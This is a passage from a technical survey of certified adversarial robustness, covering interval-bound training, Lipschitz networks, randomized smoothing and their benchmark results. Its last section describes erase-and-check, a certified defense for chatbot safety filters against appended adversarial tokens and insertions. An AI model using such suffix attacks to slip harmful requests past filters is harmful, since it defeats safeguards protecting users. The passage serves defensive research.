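The program depends only on the weights, so one solution for each pair of classes covers every image. During training, Raghunathan and colleagues used the dual form of the program, in which any setting of the extra variables gives a valid bound, so they could adjust these variables together with the weights without solving the program exactly. Their MNIST network had an error rate of 4.2 percent on unaltered digits. The certificate proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise the error rate above 35 percent.

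Wong and Kolter (2018) developed another trainable certificate at about the same time. It substitutes linear bounds backward through the layers, so it also works for deeper networks. Its relaxation is equivalent to Fast-Lin's, according to *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021).

### Training with interval bounds

Also in 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained networks with the much cheaper IBP bounds. Their loss is

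κ · L(x, y) + (1 − κ) · L_ver(x, y),

where L(x, y) is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. At the start κ is 1 and ε is 0. Over hundreds of epochs, κ falls to 0 and ε rises to its full value.

This slow start stabilizes training, because intervals widen rapidly in a network that has not adapted to them. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, found that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the width of an interval by 10 to 100, while a ReLU layer roughly halves it. With a factor of 10 per linear layer, three pairs of linear and ReLU layers make an interval 125 times wider. In 2021 Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule with an initialization and a penalty term that limit this growth.

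CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, computes the bounds on hidden units with intervals and uses linear relaxation only for the final output. During training, it gradually switches to pure IBP:

bound = β · (CROWN-IBP bound) + (1 − β) · (IBP bound), with β falling from 1 to 0.

Any such mixture is valid because both bounds are valid. In the example network at ε = 0.4, the bound moves from −0.2 to −0.6 as β falls, so training ends with the looser bound.

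### Why looser bounds can train better networks

One would expect tighter bounds to train better networks, since they overestimate the worst-case loss less. Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with each of five relaxations and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They also measured each relaxation's tightness by counting the images it could certify, over a range of radii, on a network with ordinary training.

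| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, which uses intervals only for unstable units | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation produced the best network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that this could not happen with a perfect optimizer if one relaxation is always tighter than the other, as hBox is than IBP. Because hBox certifies every network that IBP certifies, its best result is at least as good. The problem must therefore lie in how gradient descent searches for the weights, and they propose two causes.

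CROWN's bounds can jump when a weight changes slightly. Its lower line for an unstable ReLU has slope 0 if the negative part of the input interval is longer and slope 1 if the positive part is longer. Suppose a unit's input ranges from b − 1 to b + 1, where b is a weight that training can change. If b is slightly below 0, the slope is 0 and the lower bound on the output is 0. If b is slightly above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound drops to almost −1. The gradient on either side does not reflect this jump. IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on both sides.

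The other cause is sensitivity: the loss is strongly nonlinear in the weights, so its gradient is reliable only for very small steps. Fast-Lin's bounds have no jumps, so sensitivity is the more likely explanation for its poor result. Its slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of bounds that depend on earlier weights, and these ratios multiply across layers. By contrast, an IBP bound is piecewise linear in the weights of any single layer.

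The evidence for these causes is good but indirect. Jovanović and colleagues found many discontinuities on a realistic network, but modifying relaxations to improve one property often made another worse, so the effect of each is hard to isolate. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) tests the explanation more directly by smoothing the loss, and reports that this makes tight relaxations usable for training.

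Training also changes how loose the bounds are. Müller and colleagues used interval bounds on CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 and found that 65.5 percent of units were unstable after adversarial training, compared with 1.2 percent after IBP training. A stable unit needs no relaxation, so intervals that are very loose on an ordinary network can be fairly tight on a network trained with them.

CROWN-IBP's tighter bound can help at small radii, even though it makes the loss discontinuous. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each method with 300 automated trials per benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, CROWN-IBP beat IBP by about seven percentage points in ordinary accuracy and five in certified accuracy. It did best there when β, the weight on the tighter bound, stayed substantial until the end of training. At 8/255, β had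 to fall almost to zero.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

Recent methods keep interval arithmetic but apply it less strictly. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, computes intervals for only a small part of the ball.

1. Run PGD to find a point with a high loss.
2. Move that point inward, if necessary, so that a box of radius τ = λε around it fits inside the ball. The fraction λ lies between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the IBP loss on the small box.

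With λ = 1 the method is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. Müller and colleagues used λ = 0.05 in one CIFAR-10 experiment, which made the small box a twentieth as wide as the ball in every dimension.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds the two losses instead:

α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss at the attacked image. A related method, CC-IBP, mixes the margins in the same way before computing the loss.

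The table shows these losses applied to the example network at ε = 0.4. PGD starts at (0.1, 0.05) and ends at (0.4, 0.05) in every row except the first.

| Loss | Margin used | Value |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with an unlucky start | 1 | 0.31 |
| PGD with a good start, equal to the true worst case | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| SABR with λ = 0.25 | 0 | 0.69 |
| CROWN-IBP | −0.2 | 0.80 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 | 0.2 and −0.6 | 0.82 |
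| IBP | −0.6 | 1.04 |

SABR moves the attacked point inward to (0.3, 0.05) and uses a box of radius 0.1 around it. Both units stay on in this box and their outputs are at most 0.55 and 0.45, so the margin bound is 0.

SABR's loss can fall below the true worst-case loss. If the attack stops at (−0.1, 0.02), the box around that point gives a margin of 0.8 and a loss of 0.37, while the worst-case loss is 0.60. The final guarantee still holds, because a separate verifier computes certified accuracy after training by checking the whole ball.

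Experiments by Müller and colleagues indicate that full IBP training over-regularizes networks. At 2/255, the cosine similarity between the training loss's gradient and the ordinary loss's gradient, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. On average, 26 percent of units were active in the IBP network, compared with 36 percent in both the SABR network and an adversarially trained one.

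The best λ also depends on the verifier. As λ fell from 1, the share of images that interval bounds could certify dropped quickly. The share that branch and bound could certify rose at first, because the networks became more accurate, and fell only when they became too hard to verify. Better verifiers therefore let developers train with less regularization.

### What tuning changed

Researchers have usually compared certified training methods using one network per method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead searched for the full range of best trade-offs between the two. The table gives one strong configuration per method on CIFAR-10, with ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

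| Method | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33% / 60.94% | 55.11% / 33.77% |
| SABR | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

Combining attacks with propagated bounds during training clearly helps at a perturbation radius of 2/255. At 8/255, however, a well-tuned version of the 2018 method certifies as many images as its successors, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled.

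They also criticize the common practice of choosing settings by their results on the test images. When they chose settings on separate validation images, every method did worse. Setting aside a fifth of the training images may explain part of the drop, but published accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the methods would achieve on new images.

### Learning from an empirically robust teacher

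Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones but very hard to verify. Two 2026 papers try to transfer some of this accuracy to certified networks by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. In both papers, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same seven-layer architecture, CNN-7, as the student.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) compares the student's and teacher's features, the outputs of each network's last hidden layer. The ideal penalty would be the largest squared distance between the student's features anywhere in the ball and the teacher's features for the unaltered image. This is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss, so the paper's method, CC-Dist, mixes the student's features at an attacked image with IBP bounds on the student's features. It adds the resulting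 penalty to the CC-IBP loss.

AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compares predicted probabilities instead. Its loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on the attacked x) + α · L_ver,

where the KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. With ordinary labels, adversarial training can always lower the loss by enlarging the margin. A teacher's probabilities set a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student should learn a margin of ln 8 ≈ 2.1 between them. The paper suggests that this makes the loss smoother, but does not isolate the effect.

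The table gives ordinary accuracy first and certified accuracy second. ImageNet64 consists of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels.

| Data and ℓ∞ radius | CC-IBP, no teacher | CC-Dist | AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.83% / 63.51% | 81.59% / 64.43% | 79.21% / 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.13% / 34.89% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.31% / 26.45% | 43.86% / 27.61% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
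| ImageNet64, 1/255 | 26.41% / 13.56% | 28.62% / 14.12% | not tested |

CC-Dist improves both certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images, though its gain in certified accuracy at radius 8/255 is within the variation between training runs. AD-CERT certifies more images but classifies fewer unaltered ones correctly. On MNIST, AD-CERT reached 98.53 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.1 and 93.98 percent at 0.3, only hundredths of a percentage point above the best earlier results.

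The students can be verified on many more images than their teachers. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, De Palma certified a student on 64.4 percent of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images and its teacher on 1.2 percent.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* also compares the two methods under identical conditions and reports certified accuracies of 65.20 percent for AD-CERT and 59.80 percent for CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. This difference is misleading because CC-Dist ran with the settings chosen for AD-CERT. In De Palma's own experiments, CC-Dist averaged 64.43 percent.

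Better tuning can improve a network as much as distillation from a teacher. Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the CNN-7 networks that Ladner and colleagues describe for the 2026 verification competition. At 2/255, the standard CNN-7 beat the better distillation method by about two points in ordinary accuracy and one point in certified accuracy. At 8/255, its ordinary accuracy was again about two points higher, and its certified accuracy was between those of the two distillation methods. Distillation might therefore add less to a well-tuned method than the papers' comparisons suggest.

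### The gap between certified and empirical accuracy

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, bound-trained ReLU networks have a certified accuracy of about 35 percent, while the leading adversarially trained network has an accuracy of about 74 percent under attack. These numbers measure different things on very different networks. Comparing a CC-Dist student with its teacher helps separate the causes of the gap.

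| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-Dist student, CNN-7 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.52% |
| Its teacher, CNN-7 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0% of the first 500 images |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 93.68% | 73.71% | not reported |

The student's certified accuracy is only 1.3 points below its accuracy under attack, so even a perfect verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

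Certified training itself reduces accuracy more. The teacher has the same architecture but is 4.8 points more accurate under attack and 23 points more accurate on unaltered images. This gap fits the evidence of over-regularization. The teacher's 41.62 percent accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy, so the real difference in robustness may be smaller.

The other 32 points are the difference between two adversarially trained networks, so they reflect Bartoldson and colleagues' much larger network, additional training images and different training method.

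Certified training would not necessarily gain those 32 points from similar resources. At 8/255, Kaulen's wider version of CNN-7 had slightly lower certified accuracy than the standard one. Interval widths also tend to grow exponentially with depth, so loose bounds may be one reason certified networks have stayed small.

SortNet, a network built so that it cannot amplify ℓ∞ changes, reached a certified accuracy of 40.39 percent on CIFAR-10 with about the same ordinary accuracy as the CC-Dist student, so the stall at 35 percent is not a limit set by the images. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

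### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness can conflict even with unlimited data. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. One strong feature equals y with probability p, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with y.

Suppose p is 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features, each with mean 0.03y and standard deviation 1. Their average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.87 percent of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 can change the mean to −0.03y, cutting accuracy to 0.13 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 percent of the time with or without the attack.

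No classifier can avoid this conflict. In the model, an ordinary accuracy of 1 − δ limits robust accuracy to at most

δ · p / (1 − p).

For an ordinary accuracy of 99 percent, the limit is 19 percent. A classifier this accurate has to rely on the weak features when they contradict the strong one, and the attacker can create that contradiction.

A related argument starts from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero if the same input can belong to different classes. Robustness raises this minimum because a robust classifier must also give the same answer throughout the ball around each input. Suppose class A's inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B's from 1 to 2. A threshold at 1 classifies every input correctly, but with ε = 0.05 an attacker can push 5 percent of the inputs across it, and no other threshold does better.

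However, these examples assume classes that overlap or touch. If class B ran from 1.1 to 2.1, a threshold at 1.05 would be perfectly accurate and robust at every ε below 0.05. In 2020, Yang and colleagues measured such gaps in real data and found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images from different classes were about 0.21 apart in ℓ∞, more than three times the 0.063 needed for robustness at ε = 8/255. Some classifier is therefore both accurate and robust on those images.

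The two positions are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. The measured gaps concern a finite set of images, so they do not guarantee that a network can learn a robust rule for new ones. Some labels may also change inside the ball, as the unreadable images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study suggest. Even so, the study's estimated ceiling of about 90 percent is far above anything certified training has achieved.

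IBP does not make the conflict unavoidable in principle either. Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 proof that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Like Mangal and colleagues' existence result, the proof does not show that training finds such networks. In practice, the loss of accuracy grows with the radius. De Palma's CIFAR-10 student was less accurate than its teacher on unaltered images by 7 points at a radius of 2/255 and by 23 points at 8/255.

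## Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing

Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing are certified defenses that, unlike training with propagated bounds, do not need to bound every hidden unit for every input. A Lipschitz network has a built-in limit on how fast its scores can change, so its margin on an input gives a certified radius. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and takes a vote over its predictions on many noisy copies of the input. Both work on full-size ImageNet images, mostly in the ℓ2 norm.

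### From a margin to a certified radius

Let L be the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of the function that turns an input into a list of class scores. A change δ then moves the list of scores by a distance of at most L‖δ‖2. If the predicted class's score falls by a and a rival's score rises by b, the margin shrinks by a + b, while the list of scores moves by at least √(a² + b²). For a given distance, a + b is largest when a = b, where it equals √2 times the distance. Therefore

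m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖2,

and no change shorter than

m(x) / (√2 · L)

alters the prediction. With L = 1, the picture that a network calls "whale" by a margin of 1.5 has a certified radius of about 1.06. L is the same for every input, so the only computation for a new picture is the forward pass that produces its scores.

The formula requires a proven upper bound on L, which sampled gradients like those behind the CLEVER score cannot provide. A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. In ℓ2, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix lengthens a vector. The constant of a ReLU is 1.

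In an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large to be useful, and a large margin doesn't help. Brau and colleagues show this for one CIFAR-10 image, where the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 falls from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24.

### The example network in two norms

The margin of the example network is a single function, so we can bound it directly and leave out the √2. The first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which lengthens every vector by a factor of √2. The ReLUs have Lipschitz constant 1. The output step subtracts the sum of two numbers, so its constant is the ℓ2 length of (1, 1), which is √2. The product of the three constants is 2. The margin at the origin is 1, so the certified ℓ2 radius is 1/2, which equals the true robust radius.

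In ℓ∞ the same procedure certifies only half the true distance. If both inputs change by ε, one hidden unit's input can change by 2ε, so the first layer's constant is 2. If both hidden outputs change by δ, their sum changes by 2δ, so the output step's constant is also 2. The product is 4 and the certified radius is 0.25, the same as from interval bounds.

The difference depends on whether a single input change can produce the largest possible change at every layer. In ℓ2, moving from the origin to (0.5, 0) changes both hidden outputs by 0.5, the direction to which the output step is most sensitive. The first layer stretches all directions equally, so this move reaches the limit of both layers. In ℓ∞, the output step reaches its limit only if both hidden outputs change by 2ε, but (ε, ε) changes one by 2ε and leaves the other at zero. The true ℓ∞ constant is 2, not 4.

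### Keeping every layer 1-Lipschitz

Most Lipschitz networks use layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of these constants is also at most 1. Designers prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A chain of such matrices has a constant of exactly 1, so the product bound is exact for the linear layers. Brau and colleagues sort the methods by where they impose the constraint.

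The simplest way to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant near 1 is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks (2017) use a term proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only if W is orthogonal. Because training also minimizes the classification loss, the matrices end up only nearly orthogonal. The layers' constants multiply, so twenty layers with a constant of 1.05 each give a bound of 2.65 for the whole network, which divides every certified radius by 2.65.

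Parameterization makes the constraint exact. Training adjusts a free matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into an orthogonal one, for example

W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where exp is the matrix exponential. For a 2 × 2 matrix the result is a rotation, and the difference between the two off-diagonal entries of θ sets its angle. The formula has to run in every training step, but for fully connected layers the developer can store W once training is over. Convolutions are harder. Several methods apply the formula separately to each spatial frequency, which requires Fourier transforms in every layer even when the finished network is in use.

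A third approach builds the constraint into the optimizer. The weights start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix, so they never stop being orthogonal. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made this fast enough for very large networks. They noticed that each update is tiny when the learning rate is small, so a few terms of a series can replace the costly matrix exponential:

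exp(A) ≈ I + A + A²/2.

For a rotation by 0.01 radians, this shortcut lengthens vectors by about one part in 800 million. These errors add up over thousands of steps, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with pixels wrapping around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

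ReLUs are a poor match for orthogonal layers because they set all negative values to zero, erasing the differences between them. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged, so the slope is always 1 or −1.

A limit on L is not enough by itself, because a network with tiny margins has tiny certificates. Training therefore has to enlarge the margin. One common loss is

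max(0, √2 · L · ε − margin of the correct class),

which becomes zero once the network classifies the image correctly and certifies it at radius ε.

### Why ordinary attention is not Lipschitz

Transformers, the networks used in language models and many image classifiers, do not fit this scheme. Their attention layers replace each token (a piece of a word or a patch of an image) with a weighted average of all tokens. The weights depend on products of pairs of tokens, so the effect of changing one token grows with the size of the others.

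Suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, s and −s, and all the layer's weights equal 1. A small change in the first token changes its output by

(1 + 2s²) / 3

times as much. The factor is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no constant holds for every input.

Researchers have replaced the dot products in self-attention with squared distances or with cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the token vectors. The squared-distance version has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on it grows with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

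### LipNeXt and its closest rivals

Lipschitz networks are usually evaluated at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Within this radius, an attacker could change one color value by 36 brightness steps, or all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by less than a tenth of a step each. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network that uses Fourier transforms. "Generated" means training included extra images from a generative model.

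| Data | Network | Parameters | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| TinyImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2% | 29.0% |
| TinyImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
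| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet, generated | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Much of LipNeXt's advantage comes from its size. A version with 64 million parameters beat BRONet in certified accuracy by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, although it won by 3 points on TinyImageNet. On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter version is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that was trained with generated images and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Hu and colleagues did not report ImageNet results for LipNeXt trained with generated images, so it is unclear how well it could do with them.

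LipNeXt's training efficiency is a stronger result. The largest LipNeXt is 23 times the size of BRONet, but with eight graphics processors, an epoch on ImageNet took 17.8 minutes, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers at higher precision.

At the much larger radius of 1, LipNeXt certified 22.4 percent of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2 percent for LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network. On 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9 to 30.0 percent, while going from 64 to 128 layers brought no gain. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, the 256-million-parameter version did worse than the small one at the large radius of 108/255 (43.3 versus 45.9 percent). An older network, AOL, reached 49.0 percent, but its ordinary accuracy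 was about ten points lower.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any design. In 2019 Lecuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet, with a guarantee based on differential privacy, a theory about hiding individual records in published statistics. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the largest radius that the method can guarantee.

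Randomized smoothing turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f returns most often under independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every input value. Certifying one input takes four steps.

1. Run f on a few noisy copies of x, typically 100, and take the most frequent class, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on a fresh set of noisy copies, typically 10,000 or 100,000, and count how often it returns A.
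3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the probability that f returns A. The bound is valid with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16.

The formula comes from a worst-case argument. An attacker who shifts the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Class A loses the most votes if its region is a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its share of the vote is then

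Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖2/σ),

which stays above 1/2 as long as ‖δ‖2 is below σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any other region with the same initial share keeps at least as many votes. Because the worst case is a linear classifier, the certificate is exact when f is linear.

Smoothing also fits the Lipschitz framework. Brau and colleagues point out that, for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's share of the vote has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the input. With two classes, this function is zero at a tie, so dividing its value, 2.33, by the constant, 1/0.5 = 2, again gives a certified radius of 1.16. Averaging over noise therefore limits the slope, as orthogonal layers do, but without constraining the network.

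### Confidence, samples and the cap on the radius

The 99.9 percent confidence refers to the program's own random draws. For any input, even one an attacker chose, the chance that the program returns a false radius is at most 0.1 percent. If the network classifies 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as A, the lower bound on the probability of A is about 0.989, and the radius at σ = 0.5 is just under 1.15.

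Even if all n copies agree, the best lower bound on p at this confidence is 0.001^(1/n), which is below 1, so the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ with 100,000 copies or 3.2σ with 10,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million copies. Large radii therefore require strong noise, which makes the picture harder to recognize.

The example network shows both effects. The table gives its ℓ2 radius at the origin, where the original network's true distance is 0.5.

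| Noise σ | Probability of class A | Radius if we knew this probability | Typical radius with 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9999997 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.788 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

With little noise, almost every vote is for A and the cap limits the radius, but with strong noise many of the noisy copies fall in class B. The certificates apply to the smoothed classifier, whose boundary moves closer to the origin as σ grows.

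Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 noisy copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the program abstained on 12 percent of the pictures because the vote was too close to decide. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1 percent. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The ideal smoothed classifier still gives the right answer there, but a program with a limited number of copies will often abstain.

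### The weakness in ℓ∞

An ℓ2 certificate also covers an ℓ∞ ball, but a small one. If each of n input values changes by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√n, so an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of R/√n. An ImageNet image has n = 150,528 values, so √n ≈ 388. The ℓ2 radius of 1.16 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of 1.16/388 ≈ 0.003, which is less than one brightness step (1/255 ≈ 0.0039).

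Covering the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 copies, the radius is capped at 3.8σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues note in the method's favor that larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging a 56 × 56 image to 224 × 224 replaces each pixel with 16, and averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of four. A classifier could therefore cope with four times as much noise and certify four times the ℓ2 radius. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius would stay the same, because it is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n, which also grows by a factor of four.

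### Smoothing with diffusion models

A classifier trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with added noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead removed the noise before classification, using a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. They combined it with an existing classifier and trained neither further. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together form a new base classifier.

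Diffusion models normally remove noise in hundreds of small steps. A single step worked better here, and it takes much less computation when the program has to clean 10,000 copies. The researchers suggest that further steps only destroy information about the original picture, since each one adds new noise and the model has to generate details that weren't in the original.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet at three ℓ2 radii. In every row except the last, the figures come from the best noise level for each radius.

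| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% |
| Sun and colleagues, 2025 | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The highest figures are the least certain. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observed that the denoiser misestimates the noise and returns pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, so they fine-tuned the classifier on the noise patterns it handles worst. But they tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so a result of 64 percent has a margin of error of about nine points. At radius 0.5, their lead over a fine-tuned version of the 2022 method was six pictures. On CIFAR-10, where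 they tested 500 pictures, the new method also beat that version by about four to six points at radii from 0.5 to 1.

Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, mainly reduced the computation needed for certification. They trained one network to give similar internal responses to a picture at different noise levels, so it needs no separate denoiser. A smaller version of their network certified an ImageNet picture with 10,000 noisy copies in 6 seconds, compared with almost 4 minutes for the 2022 method and 52 minutes for a method that denoises in several steps and repeats the process. At radius 0.5, the 6-second version certified 62.6 percent and the 52-minute method 64.6 percent. The 2022 method certified 61.0 percent, but with a smaller classifier than in its original paper.

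*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) sets the noise level σ separately for each image. More noise allows a larger certified radius but lowers accuracy, and the best level differs between images. One smoothed classifier selects σ, and another classifies the image with that σ. The certificate is valid as long as the selected σ stays the same throughout the ball around the image, so the final radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. On CIFAR-10, the extra vote to select σ increased the time per image from 14 to 23 seconds.

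At radius 1 on ImageNet, the method certified 48.0 percent of images, compared with 41.0 percent for the previous best method with variable noise. But the 2022 method with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 52.4 percent in the same experiments and was also ahead at radii 0, 0.5 and 1.5. It certified nothing at radius 2, which is above the largest radius it can certify. Variable noise is therefore useful mainly when one classifier must cover both small and large radii.

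Discarding some noisy copies from the vote, for example those on which the classifier is unsure, can make the radius invalid. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) studies systems that do this. In one example, the input is a single number and σ is 1. The system discards every noisy value between −1 and 1, labels values below −1 as 0 and labels values above 1 as 1.

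At x = −0.1, label 0 gets 57.6 percent of the remaining votes, and the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the prediction changes at x = 0, which is 0.1 away. The formula fails because the share of discarded copies also changes as the input moves. Counting votes as a share of all copies, including those discarded, gives the correct radius of 0.1.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) propagates the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network and reports a nearly tenfold speedup. Because the approximation can differ from the real network, such a calculation guarantees robustness only if it also bounds the difference.

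### Text and language models

Certificates for text count changed words or characters. According to Brau and colleagues, Abad Rocamora and colleagues (2025) extended the Lipschitz approach to edit distance. They bound how much each layer can amplify a change measured in edits, so one forward pass gives the number of edits a text classifier withstands. The number of edits must be whole, so a calculated radius of 1.8 covers one edit and 0.8 covers none.

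Smoothing can use random deletion instead of noise. RanMASK, a 2021 method, hides random words in many copies of a text and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. If each word is hidden with probability 0.9 and an attacker replaces three words, at least one replacement is visible in only 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 percent of the copies, and the rest are unchanged. A class with more than about 77 percent of the original vote therefore keeps its majority. The guarantee covers any replacement words, not only synonyms, but the classifier has only about a tenth of the text to work with. That may be enough to recognize an article's topic, but not to detect a negation such as the one in "the drug is not safe".

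One certificate for chatbots covers the filter that detects harmful requests. Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions without the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If someone appends up to d tokens of gibberish to a request that the filter flags, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check always rejects the prompt.

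This protection requires d + 1 runs of the filter. Covering tokens inserted anywhere requires many more runs. For three insertions in a prompt of 40 tokens, including the inserted ones, the program has to check up to 10,701 versions. More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording or requests that the filter misses in their original form.

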